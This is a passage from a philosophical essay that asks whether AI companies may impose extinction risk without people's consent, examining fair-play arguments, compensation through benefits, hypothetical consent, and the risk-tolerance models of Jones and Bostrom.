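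Simmons admits that this demanding test conflicts with ordinary opinion. His example is Willie, a tenant who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but refuses to give up his weekends to help maintain it. The neighbours would call him a free rider, meaning someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Simmons disagrees, arguing that a travelling salesman who works in the same streets all day enjoys them just as much, yet it would be laughable to demand that he do yard work.

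Arneson thinks acceptance is the wrong test for something like the village watch. The sentries protect everyone in the valley, so a villager can't accept or decline their protection, but he can still exploit his neighbours by doing nothing. If robbers burst open a cash register and the money lands in a bystander's lap, she does wrong by keeping it, although she never reached for it. Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) likewise argues that failing to contribute can be unfair even when a person hasn't voluntarily accepted the good.

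Arneson restricts the principle differently, applying it only to nonexcludable goods, which are difficult or impossible to keep from one member of a group once others have them. A provider who could have negotiated a price beforehand but chose not to has made a gift and given up any complaint about unfairness.

Cullity's counterexample is a train on which passengers pay by putting a dollar in a box and nobody checks. The railway could exclude people from the train, but someone who rides without paying still seems to be a free rider. Arneson answers that there are two goods, the ride and the low fare, and that the other passengers' honesty keeps the fare low by saving the cost of inspectors. The low fare is nonexcludable among passengers, so the principle applies to it.

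Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, gives the version most useful to a developer. He points out that Nozick's examples all involve things people could easily do without. Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, but one of them would prefer to go about his business. He never asked for an army, but Klosko thinks he has a duty to serve, because physical security is necessary for an acceptable life. On Klosko's view, receiving such an indispensable good is enough to create a duty if the scheme's benefits to the community as a whole clearly outweigh its burdens and both are distributed fairly.

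### The argument for AI, premise by premise

Klosko's army matters to the case for AI because it shows that fairness can sometimes require a person to risk death for a benefit she didn't ask for. A developer could build on it as follows:

- Building frontier AI is a cooperative scheme.
- The subscriber, the office worker and the farmer all benefit from it.
- Those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of its burdens.
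- Exposure to the risk of catastrophe is part of that share.

If all of this were true, the three would have a duty to bear the risk. The duty might apply even to the farmer, who hasn't given express or tacit consent.

The AI industry is probably not a cooperative scheme. Simmons holds that no such scheme exists where people are not aware of cooperating and have no common plan or purpose. The sentries give up sleep to keep the whole village safe. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, sell rival products, and their staff and investors put in work and money for salaries and profits. Simmons doubts that even modern states qualify, partly because taxpayers tend to regard public services as something they buy from a central authority. The same reason applies to chatbot customers, who do buy a service from a company.

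Arneson is more willing to count states as cooperative schemes, since he thinks most people who pay taxes and obey the law do see themselves as contributing to a common good. He adds that a latent intention to cooperate may be enough, meaning that people would see themselves as cooperating if they understood how they interact. But it is hard to imagine rival AI companies seeing themselves this way, even if they understood how they interact.

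Customers who let a company train on their conversations come closer to cooperating, because each helps to improve a model they all use. Someone who opts out but keeps using the model benefits from what the others contribute. This hardly makes her a free rider, since the company's rules allow her to opt out. Even if she did owe the other customers a share of her conversations, that would not oblige her to bear the risks of the next model.

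### Who benefits, and from what

The subscriber has accepted AI's benefits on any definition of acceptance. The office worker is more like the man with the public address system. He can avoid the assistant only by risking his job, and he may not think its help is worth the trouble. If he thinks his employer forced it on him, he hasn't accepted its benefits in Simmons's sense.

The farmer uses no AI product, but she may still benefit from AI, for example by taking a drug that a laboratory used AI to develop. If she doesn't know that AI was involved, she can't have accepted a benefit from AI. On Klosko's view her ignorance might not matter, but he excludes spillover benefits when deciding who belongs to a scheme. A country benefits when its neighbour keeps law and order, because it avoids the problems of bordering on anarchy, but its citizens don't therefore owe the neighbour taxes.

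AI's benefits also have to be indispensable for Klosko's argument to apply to people who merely receive them. Protection from a massacre is indispensable, but people led acceptable lives before chatbots, and the farmer still leads one without them. Klosko rejects the kind of argument a developer might make in reply, that AI's many conveniences are indispensable when taken together. If a group may not make a person contribute to one good that she could do without, it "seems tyrannical" to make her contribute to several. He allows a scheme that already provides an indispensable good to add lesser ones, as when a government that defends the country also repairs its roads. An AI company that began with chatbots can't claim this exception.

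Whether people benefit at all also depends on what the alternative is. Arneson says that a scheme creates no duties if it blocks a significantly better one, because it is then harmful rather than beneficial. Some critics of AI companies believe that slower research would bring nearly the same benefits with much less danger. If they are right, the present race harms the farmer overall, even if it gives her a useful drug. A developer who denies this has to compare the race with the slower alternative, not just list what AI has done for people so far.

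### Debts that customers have already paid

Suppose the subscriber does owe something for her chatbot. A chatbot is an excludable good, because the company can close her account if she stops paying. According to *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (Klosko, 2025), people may decide for themselves whether to take such goods at the stated cost. The subscriber accepted the company's price of $20 a month, and she pays it.

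A developer can't add a further charge later. If $20 was too little, the company could have asked for $50, and Arneson would treat the difference as a gift. The same applies to the many people who use the free version, since the company could have charged them and presumably had commercial reasons not to.

The developer might answer that $20 covers the computing but not the danger that AI creates for everyone else. If so, the price is too low, and a higher one might raise money to protect the people in danger. But the subscriber can't settle a debt to the farmer by being in danger herself.

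Another problem is who decides what people owe. Klosko describes Clara, whose neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees in their street. She likes the result, and they tell her to reciprocate by painting the firehouse. Even if the trimmed trees are worth more to her than the trouble of painting, Klosko thinks the demand is unfair, because the neighbours chose both their task and hers without asking her. He adds that people tend to judge such matters in their own favour, often without noticing. A company that decided how much AI was worth to the farmer and how much danger she should accept in return would be making the same kind of demand, with billions of dollars of its own at stake.

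By contrast, Klosko argues that a citizen who must start two years of military service when she turns 18 can't discharge her duty by filming documentaries about the army instead. His reason is that democratic procedures should settle disagreements about who bears which burdens, and that citizens should follow the result. Neither Clara's neighbours nor the AI companies have used such a procedure.

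### Whether being in danger is a contribution

The argument for AI also treats exposure to risk as a way of doing one's share. This is true in the village, where bandits are more likely to get through if the sentry doesn't keep watch. But the farmer's exposure to AI risk benefits nobody. If a developer could shield her from an AI catastrophe at no cost, the subscriber's chatbot would work just as well and nobody else would be worse off.

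Arneson discusses a water-rationing scheme so inefficient that some people could comply only by bearing burdens that helped nobody. He thinks they wouldn't be acting unfairly if they used the water without bearing those burdens. By the same reasoning, even if the farmer does owe something for AI's benefits, she can't meet that obligation by being exposed to AI's risks.

A defender could reply that developers can't shield her from the danger, because it comes with the technology. On this view, she contributes by not trying to stop the work. This reply is better, since the duties Hart described are also duties of restraint. But if she has a right against the risk, her restraint would have to include waiving that right, which is what consent does, so the developer would be saying that she has a duty to consent.

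Perhaps people sometimes have such a duty, but having a duty to give permission isn't the same as having given it. If a man promises to lend his sister his car and then refuses to hand over the keys, he wrongs her, but she still has no right to break into his garage and take it. Nozick makes a related point, arguing that a person can owe something to another without giving that person a right to force it out of him.

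Arneson disagrees with Nozick because he thinks every moral obligation is a candidate for enforcement. But he requires enforcement to be proportionate to what is at stake and to how blameworthy the offender is. A railway may fine someone who doesn't pay a dollar fare, but it may not shoot him. Even if the farmer owed AI companies a few hundred dollars, exposing her to a 2% risk of death to collect it would be far out of proportion to the debt.

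Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, instead draws on the same essay by Hart to defend a right against risk. Hart argued that if people have any moral rights, they have a right to be free from coercion and restraint. Lercher extends this into a right that others not impose risks on one negligently, recklessly or intentionally. Like McCarthy's right against risk, this right can be overridden, and a person can waive it. He suggests that people who drive have implicitly agreed to endanger each other, but the farmer has done nothing comparable.

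### What a fair share of extinction risk would be

Fair play also requires that people share burdens fairly. Simmons suggests that a person's share of the burdens should be proportional to her share of the benefits. If the man in Nozick's example enjoys the broadcasts only a little, he might owe an hour at the microphone, while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half. Simmons concedes that this works only if a scheme can divide its burdens unequally. A risk of extinction can't be divided unequally, because it falls as heavily on the farmer, who gains almost nothing from AI, as on the head of an AI company who has become a billionaire.

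Klosko would not object to unequal burdens alone. In an army, some soldiers die while others do pleasant work behind the lines, and all have a duty to serve if the army assigns the tasks fairly and for good reasons. But the benefits to the community must *obviously* outweigh the burdens. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from nearly zero to 25%, so nobody can say that AI obviously passes this test, and some experts would say that it obviously fails.

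Klosko also limits what a community may demand for a cause that will probably fail. In 1836 a Mexican army surrounded the defenders of the Alamo, a fort in Texas, and asked them to surrender. Their commander, Colonel Travis, offered to let anyone leave. Klosko approves, and concludes that "hopeless causes require volunteers." AI development isn't a hopeless cause on most estimates, but the people it endangers can't opt out of the risk as the Alamo's defenders could.

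One of Klosko's examples is more helpful to developers. He doubts that a community should allow scientists to experiment on unwilling people, even if everyone would share in the enormous benefits. But if a terrible plague threatened to kill a high percentage of the community and such experiments would probably avert it, he says only that people would perhaps have a duty to comply. A developer who believes that humanity faces a disaster only AI can prevent might argue in the same way. The developer would need evidence of the disaster, just as he would if he relied on Nozick's exception for catastrophes.

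### Companies that exploit others' restraint

Fair play works better as an argument against AI companies than for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people contribute resources from cases in which they limit what they do. An agreement to slow down AI would be the second kind because it would need companies to hold back, whereas the village watch needs its members' time.

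Suppose five companies agree not to train models above a certain level of ability until they know how to control them, and a sixth keeps training them. The sixth gains from the others' restraint because fewer dangerous models exist and it has no competition in the market they left. If it hires more salesmen to win the customers the others gave up, it resembles Jones at the well, and Simmons could say that it has accepted the benefits of the agreement. Klosko could say that it has a duty to hold back even if it didn't want those benefits, because survival is indispensable. Rawls's condition that the benefits depend on nearly everyone cooperating also holds, since one reckless company might cause a catastrophe.

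Nozick describes the same temptation among people who punish wrongdoers by unreliable methods. One such person may be tolerable, but many together endanger everyone. If the others agree to limit their activities and bring the total danger below an acceptable level, each individual gains by staying out of the agreement and doing as he likes. Nozick thinks nobody has the right to pick who may continue. So if the sixth company's own activity is tolerable, the five companies have no complaint based on the total danger. But if the sixth company's model carried a 2% risk of extinction by itself, that risk alone would be a reason to stop it.

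The sixth company might object that the agreement is unfair. If the other five already have the best models, a halt would preserve their lead, and the sixth would give up its only chance to catch up. By Klosko's standards, an unfair enough agreement would release the sixth company from any duty of fair play, though not from the ordinary duty not to endanger people.

Companies that each decide independently to hold back don't have such a scheme either. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model, not because of a rule it had agreed on with its rivals. A rival that released a similar model the next day might be reckless, but it wouldn't be breaking the rules of a shared enterprise.

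Hart held that people owe duties of fair play to those who cooperate. The five companies could therefore accuse the sixth of taking advantage of them. The farmer, who has no AI research to suspend, could make a different and simpler complaint, that the sixth company is endangering her life.

### Benefits as payment

A developer could argue that AI's benefits compensate people for its risks, rather than that they create a duty to bear them. If the benefits leave people no worse off, the developer might claim to have met Nozick's standard of full compensation without paying anyone money.

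In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) describes a case that tests this idea. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or contact them, so he flies over the island and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may even admit that he is better off overall.

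Shiffrin thinks the injured man still has a complaint, because the rich man hurt him without his consent to give him something he didn't need. She thinks a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm when that is necessary to save him from a greater harm, whereas the gold is a pure benefit.

AI looks more like the rescue to someone dying of a disease it could cure, and more like the gold to the farmer, who is healthy and content. The comparison with the gold also makes the developer's conduct look better than it is, for two reasons. The rich man couldn't ask the islanders' permission, while an AI company could ask at least some of the people it endangers. And the man with the broken arm got some of the gold, while many of the people exposed to AI risk may get little or nothing.

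Lercher illustrates this mismatch with a hypothetical factory that makes a medical device. The device does far more good than harm overall, but it can't be made without toxic pollution, most of which falls on African-Americans. Lercher thinks the total benefit doesn't remove the reasons for concern. Likewise, the world's total gains from AI wouldn't weaken the farmer's complaint, because other people's gains don't compensate her.

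### What $300 a year would pay for

The claim that benefits compensate for risks can be quantified. A roofer who accepts an extra $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is accepting a rate of $10 million per life, which economists call the value of a statistical life. If *V* is this value and *p* is the added chance of death, the payment that offsets the risk is *p* × *V*. With a *V* of $10 million, the payment for a 1% risk is $100,000 per person.

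A benefit *B* would offset a risk of *B* ÷ *V*. Suppose the chatbot is worth $540 a year to the subscriber and costs her $240. Her $300 gain offsets a yearly risk of 3 in 100,000. If AI catastrophe were the only danger and its yearly probability were lower than that, she would be better off on this measure. At 1% a year, the risk would outweigh her gain by $99,700.

The $300 figure is only an illustration. An economist could measure the real figure by asking users how much money they would want to give up AI for a year. But the conclusion depends little on the answer. A gain of $3,000 would offset a risk of 3 in 10,000, and offsetting a risk of 1% would take more than 300 times the original $300. Some programmers and business owners may gain that much from AI. If the farmer gains $5 a year from cheaper goods, that offsets a risk of 1 in 2 million.

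For fair play, Klosko (2025) requires that a person's benefits at least equal the burden of what she must do in return. If the subscriber must accept a 1% risk in return for a gain of $300, then by these sums the demand falls far short of this condition.

The calculation also underprices large risks, which favors developers. Values of this kind come from small risks, such as the roofer's, and don't scale up in proportion to the risk. A man who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death won't accept $10 million for certain death, and he would probably refuse $5 million for a 50% chance of it. Money is worth less to someone who is less likely to be alive to spend it. So $100,000 is probably too low a price for a 1% risk, which is a hundred times the roofer's.

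Adding up eight billion individual prices would leave out much of what people would lose if everyone died at once. When the roofer sets his price, he can assume that his children will grow up, his wife will inherit the house and the town will go on without him. His $1,000 covers only the chance of his own death. If the risk were that his whole family would die with him, he wouldn't just multiply that price by the number of people in the house. Adding up individual prices would also leave out everyone who hasn't been born yet.

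An ordinary deadly risk and a risk of extinction can be very different even when the expected number of deaths is the same. If a pollutant gives each of eight billion people an independent 1% chance of dying, about 80 million will die, and the survivors can bury them, look after their children and ban the pollutant. If a model has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of killing no one, the expected number of deaths is also 80 million, but any deaths would leave no survivors.

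Even a correct price wouldn't be enough without an agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Lercher quotes, thinks people should be free to waive their rights against small risks "at an agreeable price". Lercher doubts this is a good way to deal with pollution, but even under Sunstein's proposal, the person at risk decides whether the price is agreeable. A developer who merely credits the farmer with $300 a year in benefits from AI hasn't let her make that decision.

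## Whether it is enough that people would have agreed

A developer could reply that he knows what the farmer would decide, because any sensible person would accept AI's risks for the sake of its benefits. This reply relies on hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that people did not give but supposedly would under stated conditions.

Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman who is bleeding internally. They operate because she can't answer, she will die if they wait, and nearly everyone in her position would say yes. But if she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, they shouldn't give her one, however sensible it would be. Their guess about her answer counts only while nobody can find out her actual answer. The farmer can be asked, and Häggström has already answered, so a developer can't use the doctors' justification. He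 needs a more general argument about what people would agree to.

### Risks that people let one another impose

In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), the legal philosopher Charles Fried imagined a common pool of risk, in which people who live together accept some danger from one another and each may endanger the rest for a serious enough purpose. As Nozick reports the idea, people would willingly let others impose normal risks on them because each gains the same freedom. For example, a woman would accept the risk of her neighbours driving past her house in exchange for being allowed to drive past theirs.

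Nozick objects that some people die as children, before they benefit from the bargain. A four-year-old killed by a car has borne the risk of other people's driving without ever driving herself. Fried's defenders could answer that the pool was still a good bet for her at birth, since most children grow up to use it. That answer is fair for driving but weaker for a model that might kill everyone in the next few years, because if it did, every small child alive would be in the four-year-old's position.

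The legal scholar George Fletcher used a similar idea to decide who should pay for accidents. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that a victim should recover damages if the risk that injured her was greater than the risks she imposed, and different in kind from them. Two pilots flying near each other impose about the same risk on each other, so neither owes the other anything merely for flying. A pilot who crashes into a house owes its owner compensation, because people on the ground don't endanger aircraft in that way.

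OpenAI and Google are like the two pilots, since each company's research endangers the other's staff. The farmer is like someone on the ground, because the companies endanger her and she doesn't endanger them. Fletcher's rule would entitle her to damages if a model harmed her, but it wouldn't let her stop the research, and damages would be no use to her if the harm were extinction.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and says that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Her advantage need not come from being allowed to impose the same kind of risk on others. Someone who never learns to drive may still gain from a system that allows cars, because it brings her food, visitors and ambulances.

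Driving meets this condition fairly well. Most of the people who impose the risk also bear it, nearly everyone gains something, and someone who only walks now could learn to drive. With frontier AI, a handful of companies impose a risk of extinction on eight billion people. A cure for cancer might reach most of those people, but most will not share in the profits. The farmer could never impose a similar risk in return, because training a frontier model costs far more than she will earn in her life.

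Lending her the money wouldn't make the exchange fair. The freedom to drive is worth having even when everybody else has it, but nobody would want the freedom to gamble with all human life if everyone else had to have it too.

A defender can object that this comparison defines the system too narrowly. The farmer has vaccines and electric light because earlier generations let inventors take chances, and allowing AI may be part of the same practice. Hansson's condition leaves room for that reply. But a system that has served her well may stop doing so once somebody adds a risk larger than all the others combined, and she could reasonably want to keep the vaccines and leave out the new risk. Developers would have a better case if binding rules kept the total risk low and gave her a real share of the gains. Even then, they would have shown that the risk was acceptable by Hansson's standard without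 showing that she had permitted it.

### What risk a self-interested person would take

Some people would accept the risk without any exchange of freedoms, because they expect to gain from AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post from his time working on safety at OpenAI, Aaronson says he might accept a 2% risk, which he calls his "Faust parameter", in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

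Some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the danger. When asked for that estimate too, he gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. He favours going ahead "with extreme caution".

Aaronson's bargain offers knowledge, which a theoretical computer scientist probably values more than most people do. A farmer who would rather leave the great questions open than take a 1-in-50 chance of losing her children has different values, but she isn't making a mistake.

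The economist Charles Jones tries to derive the acceptable risk from how people trade income against their lives. His working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a risk figure he admits is "completely made up". He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A planner who wants the most well-being for everyone should keep using AI as long as this multiple is smaller than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example.

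As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. The multiple therefore rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before it, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

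With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is below 6, so they shouldn't start at all for either value of γ.

Jones also considers a risk that people run only once, at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, he assumes, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. His cutoffs, meaning the highest risk of extinction worth taking, are these:

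| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes income infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much well-being money can add. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction are the same kind of good. Both make a person more likely to be alive.

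These figures assume that everyone is an average American, but poorer people have more to gain from growth. With Jones's yearly risk of 2% and a γ of 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American should use AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%, while the average American shouldn't accept any risk. Jones says he aims to show how the answer to whether to shut AI down changes with the assumptions, not to settle the question.

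Past behaviour doesn't produce a single number either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is less than $4,000 a person. At $10 million per life, the value American policymakers use, avoiding such a risk would be worth $30,000. There are several possible reasons for the gap, such as that most of the people in danger were old or that the restrictions removed only part of the risk. But a developer trying to infer from behaviour how much the public would pay to avoid a risk could pick either figure.

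### Surgery for eight billion patients

Jones's cutoffs are highest when AI lengthens lives, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his whole case on that benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when to launch AI far more capable than any human, he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He compares the world instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in an operation but will die without one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day.

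His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

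(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%. If people care 3% less about each year than about the year before it, the cutoff with 1,400 years falls to about 44%. For anyone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, the cutoff is 50%.

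Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, so he also tries a model in which extra years gradually lose value. On the curve he uses, a person who cares equally about near and distant years would refuse the coin flip but still accept about a 93% chance of death for an expected 1,400 years. This result should raise doubts about the curve rather than trust in the 93%, because economists estimate such curves from choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

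Most of the paper is about when to launch AI, rather than a choice between launching now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. According to the appendix, if people discount the future by 3% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should launch immediately when the risk starts at 1%, wait 2.6 years when it starts at 20%, and wait 11.3 years when it starts at 50%. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

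He says this advice could change considerably if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safer, because most of them would still be alive. He doesn't say how likely such a breakthrough is.

The surgery comparison leaves out the most important part of consent, which is that a surgeon asks the patient. A reader who commented on the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes this objection, complaining that the analysis leaves no place for the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. People also care about things that a count of healthy years omits, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.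 The commenter expected others to quote the paper without that caveat. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper under a headline that ends "so we should go for it".

### A healthy child and a dying patient

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction and that waiting five years would cut the risk to 5%. A healthy ten-year-old will almost certainly live through those five years. Using Bostrom's figures for life after a successful launch, her life expectancy is 1,120 years if the launch is today and about 1,335 if it is in five years, so she should want to wait. A cancer patient who can expect to live one more year also gets 1,120 years from a launch today. If the launch is in five years, he will almost certainly die before it, and his life expectancy is about ten years.

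They disagree even more sharply if AI's medical gains are modest. Suppose AI would give the patient 40 years instead of one, and the child 80 years instead of 70. On life expectancy alone, the patient should accept any risk below 97.5%, and the child any risk below 12.5%. By this measure, the patient should accept a 20% risk that the child should refuse.

Bostrom recognises this conflict. He writes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and secure, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. He also notes that people may not want what is best for their own survival. An old woman with a beloved grandchild, for example, might prefer to wait even though she would probably die before the launch.

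A defender could ask what someone would choose if she didn't know whether she was the child or the patient. Rawls used this kind of choice, behind what he called a veil of ignorance, to work out principles of justice. If one person in a hundred is in the patient's position and the rest are in the child's, her life expectancy is 1,120 years with a launch today and about 1,320 with a launch in five years, so she should choose to wait. Waiting may well be the fairest decision, but the patient, who knows which of the two he is, loses almost everything by it.

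Other people are also bad at guessing what a patient would choose. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their lives. It is also a reason to distrust an AI company that claims to know what eight billion strangers would say, since even people deciding for a single patient misjudged that patient's wishes.

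### Whether a hypothetical contract permits anything

Even for a single person, what she would agree to depends on what we assume she knows. Bowen (2022) discusses a parallel problem about desires in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. A man wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Going by what he wants now, he should eat the pie, but he probably wouldn't eat it if he knew about the allergy.

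Giving the person all the facts creates another difficulty, which Bowen takes from the legal philosopher John Oberdiek. Someone who knew everything would know whether the harm was going to happen, so she would have no risk left to accept or refuse. Bowen therefore imagines a person who knows everything relevant before the decision except how it turns out. If the allergy strikes half the time, she knows that probability. For AI, though, nobody knows the probability of extinction, so a developer who asks what well-informed people would accept has to choose one for them, and his choice will largely determine their answer.

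Suppose he could solve this problem and show that the farmer would have agreed. In the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view, that would still not bind her. Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all," rather than a weaker kind of contract. His example is a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

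The same point applies to permission. The owner of the painting would have let the buyer carry it away on Monday, but anyone who takes it on Wednesday without asking is stealing it. People also like to decide such things for themselves, so a woman who would happily have lent her sister a coat may still be angry if her sister takes it without asking.

Dworkin thought that hypothetical agreements had some use. In another of his examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would have agreed to throw it in if somebody had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. He isn't bound by an agreement he never made, but the fact that he would have made it helps to show that throwing in the hand is fair, and that only someone with money at stake would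 object.

Developers can use hypothetical consent in this way too. If nearly everyone would accept a risk, knowing what is known but not how AI would affect them personally, that is a good reason to think the risk is reasonable. The argument is strong for a one-in-a-billion risk from software that helps doctors read X-rays. It is much weaker for a risk of several per cent, because sensible assumptions put the highest acceptable risk anywhere from 1.9% to 97%. The poker example also counts against the developers, because here they are the ones with a stake in the outcome.

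A libertarian who accepts this use of hypothetical consent has changed his theory. On Nozick's view, a person's rights let her refuse a deal that others consider good for her. She may turn down a fair price for her house because she likes the kitchen, and nobody may force her to sell by showing that a rational owner would have sold. If the reasonableness of a risk is enough to justify imposing it, her refusal no longer settles the matter, and permission depends on whether somebody else has weighed the costs and benefits soundly. That view is respectable and resembles McCarthy's, but it doesn't require her consent.

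The change would probably also justify taxes that he opposes. Someone who didn't know whether she would be born rich or poor, healthy or disabled, would very probably agree to taxes that pay for schools and medical care. Rawls reached much of his theory of justice in this way, and Nozick spent a long chapter attacking it. A libertarian who rejects hypothetical agreement as a reason to let the state take 30% of the farmer's income can't then use it as a reason to let a company risk her life.

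The libertarian might instead use hypothetical agreement to define rights. On this version, people would never have agreed to a right against every tiny risk, so the farmer has no such right to waive. This explains better than Nozick does why nobody needs permission to drive. But the libertarian would then be deriving rights from what people would agree to, rather than starting with rights they simply have, and he would have to ask what else they would agree to. They might well want a right against large risks of death, and they might also agree to the taxes.

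A libertarian can use hypothetical consent without abandoning his theory if he limits it, as doctors do, to someone who can't be reached and whose own values make her answer clear. This would cover a hiker who breaks into a burning cabin to drag out a sleeping stranger, but not a company that releases a model after a year of preparation, during which it could have asked at least some of the people in danger.

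### Children and people who are not yet born

About two billion people are under 15. They can't give valid consent to a serious risk of death, so someone else, normally a parent, has to decide for them. A father may agree to dangerous surgery for his daughter if she needs it, but not because the surgeon will pay him or because the operation will help other patients, since his authority is meant to serve her interests.

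This allows the parents of a child with a fatal illness to accept a large risk from AI on her behalf, if they believe AI is her best chance of survival. The parents of a healthy ten-year-old have much less reason to accept it, at least while waiting would make AI safer. Neither couple can decide for the other's child, although a launch would expose both children to the same risk of extinction.

People who don't exist yet can't agree to anything, so nobody has authority from them, but they can still be wronged. If a company buries a drum of poison that leaks 150 years later, it wrongs whoever drinks the water, even though none of the victims was alive when it buried the drum. In the same way, a company might wrong people born in 2100 if it left them a world in which AI systems had taken over all the important decisions from humans.

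Asking whether these people would have agreed is a weak test, because a developer can secure approval by changing who will be there to give it. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Most of those who grow up under the rule of machines would never have existed if developers had been more careful. As long as their lives were worth living, they might say on reflection that they were glad of the carelessness.

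Extinction is an even stranger case because it leaves no future people to complain. A theory based only on consent and individual rights therefore has trouble explaining why it would be worse for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die, beyond the loss to the last few people. Someone who thinks the missing generations matter needs other grounds, such as the value of the lives they would have had.

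Häggström quotes an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths if one counts only people alive today, and to ten billion if one also counts these future people. Häggström thinks there is a lot to be said for counting them, but he now regards it as an impractical detour when AI may kill the people now alive by 2030. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says he will consider them in later work. His 97% cutoff therefore applies only to the question of what would be best for people who already exist, which is narrower than the question of whether to launch.

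Jones shows that counting future people needn't make a planner more cautious. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many later generations would enjoy the longer lives. In his simpler case, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who cares equally about all generations would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for this. For the farmer, this would mean an even chance of dying soon, for the sake of people who will never be able to say whether they wanted her to take that chance.

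## Whether a vote, a poll or a government can consent for everyone

The planners in Jones's models decide for everyone without asking anyone. Democracies consult people but still impose risks on those who object. When a city council votes for a new airport, residents under the flight path bear some risk of a crash whether or not they supported it, and most people think the council is allowed to go ahead. If a vote could permit AI risk in the same way, developers wouldn't need each of eight billion people to agree. They would need collective consent, meaning a decision by a vote or a government that people take to bind or speak for every member of a group.

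### When everyone has a veto

Häggström looks to collective consent because he thinks individual consent leads to a dilemma, which he takes from Hansson. If everyone a project affects can veto it, large projects will never go ahead, and the technological progress that has made the world much richer will stop. If they cannot, some of them will bear the project's risks without having agreed.

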